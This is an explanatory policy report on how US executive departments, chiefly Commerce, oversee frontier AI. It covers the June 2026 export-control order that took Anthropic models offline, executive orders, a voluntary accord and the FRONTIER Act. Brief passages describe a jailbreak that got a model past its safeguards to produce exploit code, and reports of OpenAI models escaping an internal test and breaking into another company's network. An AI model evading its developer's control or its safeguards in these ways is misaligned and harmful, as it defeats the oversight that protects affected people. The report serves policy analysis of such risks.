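# Giving Executive Departments Authority over Frontier AI: How the Power Is Structured and Whether the Agencies Are Fit to Hold It

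## What does it mean to delegate AI oversight to an executive department?

A legislature delegates when it gives an executive body the power to make rules, decide cases or issue orders. In practice, a legislature that wants oversight of the most capable AI systems names an official or agency and leaves much of the detail to them, though it could write every requirement into a statute. Most governments that have delegated this oversight have chosen a ministry or department under a politician who answers to the head of government. In the United States, the usual candidate is the Department of Commerce.

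Oversight applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Capability is hard to define in law, so legislators tend to rely on the amount of computation in training as a proxy. A common threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine frontier AI bills, codes and voluntary commitments up to June 2026. It notes that US bills often combine a high threshold like this with a cost or revenue test. The EU sets a lower threshold and can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk.

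Oversight can be as mild as publishing technical standards for developers to follow. An agency may also test models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and collect reports of serious incidents, which New York's RAISE Act requires within 72 hours. Two much stronger powers are pre-release approval, which bars a developer from releasing a model until the government permits it, and emergency orders, which suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The stronger powers have less political support. All nine frameworks in the comparison expect developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and reduce them. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully, but CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois,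 Michigan or New York. These activities also require different abilities, so a laboratory that measures models well may have no experience of ordering a company to stop developing or releasing one.

### Departments, bureaus and independent agencies

*Sourcebook of United States Executive Agencies* (Lewis and Selin, 2012) counted 15 executive departments, each led by a secretary whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Most departments contain between 10 and 15 bureaus, which are distinct agencies with their own staff and history. Several departments, including Commerce, work more like holding companies than single organizations. A bureau can have a good deal of autonomy because Congress often gives legal authority directly to its chief rather than to the secretary.

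When a statute gives a function to a department's head, the head can usually pass it to a subordinate and later move it elsewhere, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025). In 2003, for instance, the secretary of homeland security moved the Federal Air Marshal Service from one component of the department to another, and it moved back in 2005. When a statute names a particular officer, other officers may not act in that officer's place. The Justice Department's lawyers hold that the president cannot shift a bureau's statutory duties to a different department without an act of Congress.

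A stand-alone executive agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency or NASA, reports directly to the president rather than through a department secretary. Lewis and Selin regard the difference between such an agency and a department as mainly symbolic, except that departments tend to have more political appointees. The Department of Education had close to 150 appointees for about 4,500 employees, while NASA had 18 for more than 18,000. Agencies with many appointees are more likely to respond to the White House and to let partisan politics affect their daily work.

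"Independent agency" has no settled definition. Some scholars apply the term to any agency outside the departments, and others reserve it for bodies with certain protective features. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Law Primer* lists six such features, starting with leaders whom the president may dismiss only for cause and a board or commission at the top instead of a single head. The pattern goes back to the Interstate Commerce Commission of 1887, which had five members on staggered six-year terms, no more than three of them from one party. An independent commission can also sit inside a department, as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission does in the Department of Energy, where Congress placed it. Unless Congress specifies otherwise, a new agency ends up as a hierarchical body within a department.

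The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress in late 2026, would place a frontier AI regulator in the Department of Commerce. The department dates from 1903, had about 47,600 employees by Lewis and Selin's count, and runs the census, the patent office and the weather and oceans agency. Two of its bureaus matter most for AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement methods and technical standards. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies may go to which foreign buyers. Within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models and is the industry's main point of contact with the government. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements under which CAISI evaluates models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic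 and OpenAI. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and its current page on NIST's website is titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

### Why legislatures delegate

Legislators most readily cite expertise and speed as reasons to delegate. The 535 members of Congress and their staffs cannot run experiments or gather data on every technical subject, and a bill must pass both chambers before anything changes. *Delegating Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999) illustrates the point with airline safety. The subject is technical, and legislators earn little credit when planes land safely but face intense scrutiny when one crashes. Congress and the president also largely agree on the goal of fewer accidents at a tolerable cost. Tax law is just as complicated, but Congress writes it in great detail itself because special tax breaks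 are valuable favors to hand out.

A legislature may also delegate to commit itself to a policy, because it does not trust its own future behavior. Lewis and Selin give the example of the Federal Reserve, created in 1913. Congress and the president accepted that elected politicians would be tempted to manipulate the currency, so they put monetary policy partly beyond their own control.

Critics of delegation put more weight on legislators' desire to avoid blame. If an agency makes an unpopular decision, a legislator who voted to create the agency can join the complaints. This is surely part of why legislators delegate, but it cannot be the only reason. *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999) examined 257 major US laws from 1947 to 1992 and found 25 that delegated nothing to the executive. Many of the 25 dealt with taxes, Social Security or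 the minimum wage, contentious subjects that a Congress trying to avoid blame should have delegated first.

Epstein and O'Halloran explain delegation as a principal-agent problem. The principal, here Congress, wants something done, and the agent, here the executive, knows more about how to do it but has aims of its own. They compare the choice to a firm's decision whether to make a part or buy it. Legislating in detail takes time and produces clumsy bargains between members. Delegating avoids both problems but risks drift, in which the agency moves policy away from what Congress intended. Suppose Congress and the president agree on a policy and an agency then shifts it towards what the agency's leaders prefer. Reversing the shift normally requires the House, the Senate and the president to act together, so the new policy survives if any one of them prefers it to the old one. Congress can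 guard against drift with tight instructions, for example by fixing the permitted level of a chemical in the statute. But the tighter the instructions, the less Congress benefits from the expertise it delegated to obtain. No procedure removes this problem entirely, because the principal cannot fully check an expert's work without becoming an expert too.

One prediction of the account is the ally principle: legislators grant more discretion to agents who share their aims. To test it, Epstein and O'Halloran needed a number for discretion. They first took the share of a law's major provisions that delegate authority to the executive. They then looked for 14 kinds of constraint, among them time limits, reporting duties, public hearings and rights of appeal, and reduced the first figure in proportion to how many kinds were present. In symbols:

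discretion = r − (k / 14) × r

where r is the share of provisions that delegate and k is the number of kinds of constraint in the law. A law with ten provisions, four of which delegate, has r = 0.4. If it contains seven of the 14 constraints, half of that comes off and its discretion is 0.2.

Discretion averaged 0.18 across the 257 laws, so Congress seldom delegated power without constraints. It was about 0.04 lower when the president's party did not control both chambers of Congress, as the ally principle predicts. It was higher in laws from committees that held many hearings, which Epstein and O'Halloran used as a sign of complexity. The index is crude because it counts provisions without weighing them, so an appropriation for an inter-American program in 1961 scores 1.00 and the Clean Air Act amendments of 1966 score 0.57. Party is also a rough proxy for what officials want. Still, the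 pattern held across several versions of the test, and a difference of 0.04 is not trivial against an average of 0.18.

The principle has exceptions. Gersen and Vermeule (2012), in *Delegating to Enemies*, argue that legislators sometimes do better to delegate to agents who do not share their preferences, or whose preferences they cannot yet know. One possible reason is that a legislature may delegate to commit itself to a policy it would later be tempted to abandon, and an agent with the same temptations would be of little help.

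Frontier AI fits the airline example only in part. The need for expertise is at least as great, but monitoring the regulator is harder. Plane crashes are public and can be counted, whereas the state bills on frontier AI aim mostly at rare catastrophes, typically with dozens of deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A regulator could do its job badly for years with nothing visible going wrong. Legislators also rely on what political scientists call fire-alarm oversight, in which they wait for affected groups to complain instead of inspecting an agency's work themselves. Because AI developers are few and well organized, unlike the public that would suffer from a catastrophe, complaints that a regulator is too strict will probably reach Congress sooner than complaints that it is too lax.

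### Seven parts of a delegation

Two laws can name the same department and give it very different amounts of power. They can differ on seven questions: who holds the power, over whom, what triggers it, what it permits, by what procedure, with what resources, and who can review or reverse the result. The commission that Congress set up in 1988 to close military bases is a compact example. It ruled on the government's own property, so it was not a regulator in the ordinary sense, but its statute clearly settled all seven, as Epstein and O'Halloran describe.

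| Part | The base-closing commission of 1988 |
|---|---|
| Who holds the power | Twelve commissioners, whom the secretary of defense chose in consultation with Congress |
| Over whom | The Defense Department, as the owner of the bases |
| What triggers it | A finding that closing or shrinking a base would save more than it cost within six years |
| What it permits | A single list of bases to close or shrink, which took effect unless the secretary or Congress rejected it |
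| By what procedure | No environmental impact statement for the list itself, and no amendments to it by anyone |
| With what resources | A staff of its own, at most half of them former Defense Department employees |
| Who can review or reverse it | The secretary, within 15 days; Congress, by joint resolution within 45 working days; the courts, if someone challenged the environmental statement for an actual closing within 60 days |

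Party suspicion explains much of this design. The Democrats who controlled Congress believed that a round of base closings after the Vietnam War had fallen mainly on their districts, and they did not want a Republican defense secretary to decide closings alone. Two years later, their suspicion gained some support when Dick Cheney, then defense secretary, proposed a separate list that would have put more than 99% of the job losses in Democratic districts. *Delegating Powers* also tests more generally whether Congress gives power to officials further from the president's direct control when government is divided.

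A 1976 environmental review requirement had stopped base closings for a dozen years before the commission recommended closing 86 bases and realigning 54 more. The House voted heavily against blocking the list. Small details in the statute also mattered. A Virginia congressman had the six-year payback test added because Fort Monroe, the base in his district, still held unexploded Confederate shells. Clearing them would have cost more than closing the base would have saved in 25 years, and the base stayed open. In an AI bill, the clauses on thresholds and deadlines deserve as much attention as the choice of agency.

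Most of the argument about overseeing frontier AI is over which agency should do it. Lewis and Selin write that Congress may pass over an existing agency for a new task because the agency lacks the expertise or because it may resist work that its staff see as outside their main mission. Critics raise a version of each concern about Commerce. The first question is whether its officials know enough about frontier models to set standards, judge test results and decide when to order a halt, and, if they don't, whether the department can hire or borrow people who do. Lewis and Selin also class Commerce as a "clientele-based" department, along with Agriculture and Labor, and its clientele is business. The second question is therefore whether officials whose job is to help American companies grow will be willing to restrain some of the most valuable of them, and whether officials in any other agency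 would be more willing.

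## What power over frontier AI do US departments already have?

Congress has passed no statute on the oversight of frontier AI, so departments rely on older laws, presidential orders and voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to force two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

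### The reporting duty of 2024

The federal government first placed a duty on frontier AI developers through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president impose some economic controls, such as requiring companies to put defense contracts first. President Biden used it in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which told the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of powerful models. Reporting began in January 2024. Developers whose models posed risks to national security had to give Commerce "vital information", including safety test results, before a public release, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). Industry groups complained that government review would slow innovation. Commerce declined to name the companies that had to report.

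The duty only required disclosure, so Commerce could not use the order to delay a release even if a developer reported an alarming test result. Because the duty rested on a president's order, the next president could end it without Congress. Trump revoked Order 14110 when he returned to office in January 2025. Another order that month called for a national strategy to advance US dominance in AI, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan And Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) reports.

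### Export controls before June 2026

Export law is a stronger tool, because a company that exports a controlled item without a license can face criminal penalties. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce decides through BIS which items need a license. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

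BIS can require a license without first writing a public rule. It does this by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company needs a license from that moment on. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and public restrictions have often followed, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

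Until June 2026, these export controls applied to AI mainly by restricting chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended them to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule, and in May 2025 Commerce announced that it would rescind it, saying it would have "stifled American innovation".

### The order against Anthropic

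On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that block many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

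Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify pulling them from everyone (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get an individual license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any failure to comply, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic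 models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

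Neither ground fits a chatbot easily. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, still finds the authority plausible. If a model's answers contain the information needed to build a cyberattack tool that the regulations cover, the answers themselves might count as technology.

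Remote access is a bigger difficulty, because customers use these models over the internet while the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members did not think BIS already had it. A control on the weights alone would have had a stronger legal basis. But Rozenshtein points out that it would not have affected ordinary customers, and it could have locked out some of the foreign researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

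The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter's license requirement applied to a Canadian programmer as much as to a Chinese officer. Mayer Brown calls this breadth unprecedented.

### Was the danger real?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The company later tested other models on the same material and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts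 signed an open letter supporting the company.

Anthropic had a large financial stake in this argument. But its claim is specific and others could check it, while the government published no evidence for its own. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the June version of the safeguards and a later upgrade, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The public evidence favors Anthropic on the facts, though officials may have had classified evidence.

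Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Some observers suspected that the June order continued this dispute. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, which fits that suspicion but also fits the simpler explanation that officials had a jailbreak report about only one company. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If so, Commerce reversed the government's own judgment in three days.

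### Congress, the courts and the withdrawal

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House, 2026). They asked for the factual basis of the military intelligence finding, the criteria for restoring access, and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether other models, including ones that anybody can download, had the same capability. Finally, they asked whether Commerce had carried out either the interagency process or the public notice that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology for control.

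Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place, because an "is informed" letter does not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a license application does (S&P Global, 2026). His answer explains why the letter had no review, but not how Commerce could use the emerging technology power without the steps that Congress attached to it. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis of the risk, Kessler said that CAISI was responsible for assessment.

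Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with developers in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it sued the US government in Washington, alleging "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the 2018 act and asked the judge to vacate the directive. It dropped the case once access returned, according to a note from its lawyers, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge ruled on whether Commerce had the power it used, so the department can claim that power again.

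Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick let roughly 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Officials had at first told *Wired* they wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards, which security experts thought might be impossible. They eventually accepted a much weaker assurance. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests.

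Anthropic also committed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols and standards for its releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. His letter contained no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The firm had just represented Legion and is hardly neutral, but nobody seems to have disputed its account of the letter's contents.

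Export law can stop the distribution of a model within an evening. But it restricts access by nationality, so a developer that could verify its users' citizenship could have gone on serving every American, including criminals. A license requirement also does not require a company to test a model, report an accident or stop training. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the network of another company, Hugging Face. Export controls would do little to prevent an accident like that, because it can happen without any foreign customer.

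### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals mostly with cybersecurity. It puts the Treasury, the Defense Department's National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of frontier models. It gave them 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA director decides, after consulting other officials, which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models".

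The same three bodies had to design a voluntary framework for those models. A participating developer gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the developer and the government then choose together which partners get it early. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

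BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, found one other notable change from the draft. The White House added the secretary of commerce, acting through the director of NIST, to the officials whom the three lead bodies must consult. The order gives Commerce no other role and does not mention CAISI, even though CAISI was already testing frontier models under its own agreements.

But the order did not take any authority away from Commerce either. Its disclaimer that nothing authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models covers only the section on frontier models. A later clause preserves whatever authority the law already gives to any department. Export control was one such authority, and Lutnick used it ten days later. The wording of the order and the letter is therefore compatible, though the two looked strange together to the companies.

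An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself require a private company to hand over a model. This one also contains no penalty for developers that don't participate. Kessler came close to announcing one in July, when he told the House that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of companies that ignore the order's framework, and that companies now know it. A White House request had already worked in late June, when OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted organizations, a restriction it had not planned. OpenAI released the models generally on July 9.

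### Voluntary agreements

CAISI's May 2026 agreements cover tests before and after a model's release. Developers may hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testing these versions helps CAISI measure what a model could do if somebody broke its safeguards, which is hard to learn from a model that refuses dangerous requests. The agreements do not let CAISI block a release, but CAISI can tell the developer that a model is dangerous, and it can also tell BIS, which can block the release.

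Anthropic's promises after June go further than this. It offered earlier access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. Anthropic calls these promises voluntary, and some of them continue earlier work. But it published them on the day Commerce lifted the controls, when it had already received Lutnick's warning about reimposing the controls. Another developer might reasonably doubt that it could refuse the same terms.

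On September 29 the White House turned to the companies' own controls. Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team and then an outside auditor to check that the controls work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports.

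National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is not legally binding, sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. The accord also doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. An audit could therefore be a month inside the company with full access to its models, or just a few interviews and a checklist.

The administration gave the follow-up to a new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department and the government's personnel office, so none of the group's leaders is from Commerce. The group has 120 days from early October to report to the president on AI's risks, standards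 for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. Its reported charter also raises the question of whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about breaches and jailbreaks.

At its first meeting, in October, the group agreed to develop ways for laboratories to send the government early warnings of such incidents. It did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. By November 12 its members were discussing national standards for how developers report safety incidents. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that companies had often disclosed their models' escapes from test environments weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

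The accord gained deadlines on December 3, when members of the SI Force met the signatories. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are also to announce by then how they will monitor their models, including how they will keep them from entering other systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls should follow by January 31, 2027, and the board committees aim to meet by the same date. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but the accord provides no remedy if it hasn't.

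### Is the process ad hoc and opaque?

Five Democratic senators told the administration in a letter of August 3, 2026 that even a justified intervention does harm if the standards behind it are "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable". They accepted that officials may have been responding to real security concerns in June. They asked for the criteria, the legal authorities, the names of the responsible agencies and the process for a company to contest a decision, and they urged the administration to work with Congress on a statute.

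The description "ad hoc" is easy to support. Within one month, one developer received a license requirement backed by criminal penalties and another received a request, and no published standard explains the difference. Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's own AI Action Plan, complained that the requirements for approval kept changing and were "always a secret, even to the administration itself". He was about to join OpenAI at the time, which may have biased him, but he also knew the administration's policy from the inside.

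The case for the description "opaque" became stronger the day after the senators wrote. The framework for voluntary reviews was ready on schedule by August 1, and officials went through it with companies in Washington on August 4, but the White House had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Companies that were not at the meeting had to decide whether to join a scheme they had not read. Smaller laboratories objected, and critics warned that the government might be quietly choosing who gets a head start (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

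The senators have weaker evidence for their claim that the process drives customers to Chinese models. They cite, among other evidence, the share price of one Chinese laboratory, which roughly doubled after the June 12 order. But a share price reflects what investors expect, and this one may have risen for other reasons. The mechanism is plausible, and CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that overly strict controls have sent buyers to foreign alternatives before, even inferior ones. But 18 days is a short time for a large company to change its supplier, and nobody has yet shown that many did.

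The administration has a serious case for working this way. A jailbreak can spread in days, while a rule that requires public notice and comment usually takes many months. Officials can tailor a private letter to one model and withdraw it as soon as the developer fixes the problem, as they did in June. AI also changes so quickly that detailed technical rules may be out of date before they take effect, and developers know things about their models that regulators do not. Kessler told the House that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", and Trump argues that regulation would hold the country back in competing with China. Voluntary arrangements have also produced commitments from six companies, with dates attached, at a time when Congress had passed nothing.

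Most of that is an argument for speed, which does not require secrecy. The government has a fair reason to classify the tests themselves, since they might show attackers which abilities to look for. It is much harder to see why it should withhold the procedure, such as who decides, by when, and how a developer can answer the evidence. Mayer Brown describes a better approach under existing law, in which BIS could publish a control in a holding category of its export list, with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. This would not solve the problem of remote access, but companies would at least know what the thresholds were.

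Officials have also had less flexibility in practice than it might seem. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government has no standard way to evaluate a model's security risks and no proportionate remedy when it finds one. Officials could not order Anthropic to fix the jailbreak within a week, or to restrict only the hacking functions while it did so. They could ask, and when the company refused, they turned to a worldwide license requirement. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Even the September accord states that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

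## How would the FRONTIER Act divide power inside Commerce?

The FRONTIER Act would write into law a procedure for halting a dangerous AI model. Commerce had no such procedure when it acted against Anthropic in June 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on July 23 as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. Trahan outlined a revision in November, but the July text describes the design in more detail.

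The act would divide power among three officials. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules, receive developers' reports and license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess how well a developer manages catastrophic risk. The secretary of commerce would issue emergency orders. The attorney general, who heads the Justice Department, would take violators to court.

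### Three tiers of developer

The bill covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Larger companies have more duties, with size measured over the previous 36 months and affiliates included.

| Tier | Size over 36 months | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | A public report on each new or substantially modified model, no later than its release; notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
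| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | The duties above, plus a public safety framework that it must follow, a yearly outside audit of whether it does, registration with Commerce, and a summary every three months of the risks from models it uses internally |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | The duties above, plus ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |

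Critical safety incidents include theft of model weights and loss of control of a model. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Because the harm must come from a single incident, thousands of small AI-run frauds would not count, however large the total.

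A company must meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that had raised $20 billion and spent it all on training, but had earned only $40 million, would stay in the lowest tier and would not have to write a safety framework. Revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do, though Obernolte's office calls the bill "risk-based" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

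The bill's forerunner, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, set a single threshold of $500 million in annual revenue (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Every frontier developer above it would have needed both a framework and an IVO. The July bill lowers the threshold to the equivalent of about $17 million a year for a framework and raises it to about $1.7 billion a year for an IVO.

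The under secretary could raise any of these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The bill calls for a review at least every two years and a published explanation. Each threshold should cover the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk and no others, and should reflect advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware.

For computing power, those advances are mostly a reason to lower the threshold. If better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with a fifth of the operations, a model that once took 10^26 would take 2 × 10^25, and the bill would no longer cover it. Only Congress could lower the threshold to include it. The sponsors presumably wanted to stop a regulator from extending its own reach to small companies, and inflation is a good reason to raise the money thresholds over time. But the computing threshold determines whether the bill applies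 at all, and the under secretary can only raise it, when the power to lower it would be more useful.

### Rules, reports and licenses

Within 180 days of enactment, the under secretary would have to issue three sets of regulations, each after public notice and comment. The first would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The second would govern how IVOs get and keep their licenses. The third would define how big a change to a model must be before the developer must publish a new report, and how big a change to a framework requires a public justification. Confidential channels for incident reports would be due by the same date.

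If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, all of this would be due by June 30. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* (2026), points out that the secretary would first have to find and vet an under secretary, who would then have to set up an office. Rules with public comment are slow even at an established agency, so the deadline looks unrealistic.

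A delay would matter most for the IVOs. Large developers must have a framework one year after enactment, whether or not the rules are ready. But the duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the under secretary first licenses one that can take on a client, and the bill sets no deadline for that license. If the rules came out on time and the first license followed six months later, the very large developers would have until the end of 2028 to hire an IVO. The first assessment might then arrive in mid-2029.

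The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office describes the under secretary's rulemaking authority as "narrow". It is narrow in subject matter, but it is less clear how much the rules could demand. The bill requires a framework to identify the risk thresholds that the developer uses, which suggests that the developer chooses them. The under secretary could probably require a threshold for biological weapons, for example, but might not have the authority to set its level.

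To get a license, an applicant must submit a plan that describes its tests and methods, its procedure for prescribing fixes and checking them, and the qualifications of its staff. It must also explain how its methods will keep up with the technology. The under secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Expert panels may advise the under secretary.

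The under secretary must revoke a license if the IVO loses its independence, departs materially from its plan, or falls behind the technology. The under secretary must also revoke it if a model the IVO verified turns out to fall short of the bill's standard, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Revocation is the main check on an IVO because the bill protects it from lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless a plaintiff proves by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's willful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

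Each developer picks its own IVO from those with a license. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the IVO model and campaigns for it, expects competition to improve the assessors' methods. Competition could also reward lenient assessors. The bill has some protection against this. The under secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to check an earlier one, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, must report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the industry.

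After an assessment, the developer has 14 days to describe how it will act on the IVO's recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to judge whether the response is adequate, and its opinion goes to the under secretary. The July text does not clearly require the developer to carry out the recommendations. The licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might create such a requirement, but the bill's penalties for developers in this part cover failures such as not hiring an IVO, denying it access or not filing reports. Fathom wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Its criticism carries more weight because it supports the bill and has an interest in seeing it pass.

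The under secretary cannot fine anyone. For most breaches of the reporting and verification duties, the US attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general who have opted in to receive developers' reports can sue too, though their cases pause if the federal government brings its own over the same violations. The states' power to sue offers some protection against an administration that prefers not to enforce the rules. Emergency orders lack this protection because only the US attorney general can enforce them.

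### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

An IVO has to judge whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. In simplified form, a model passes if

p × B > q × C

where B is the benefit, p is the chance of getting it, C is the harm from a catastrophe and q is the chance of that.

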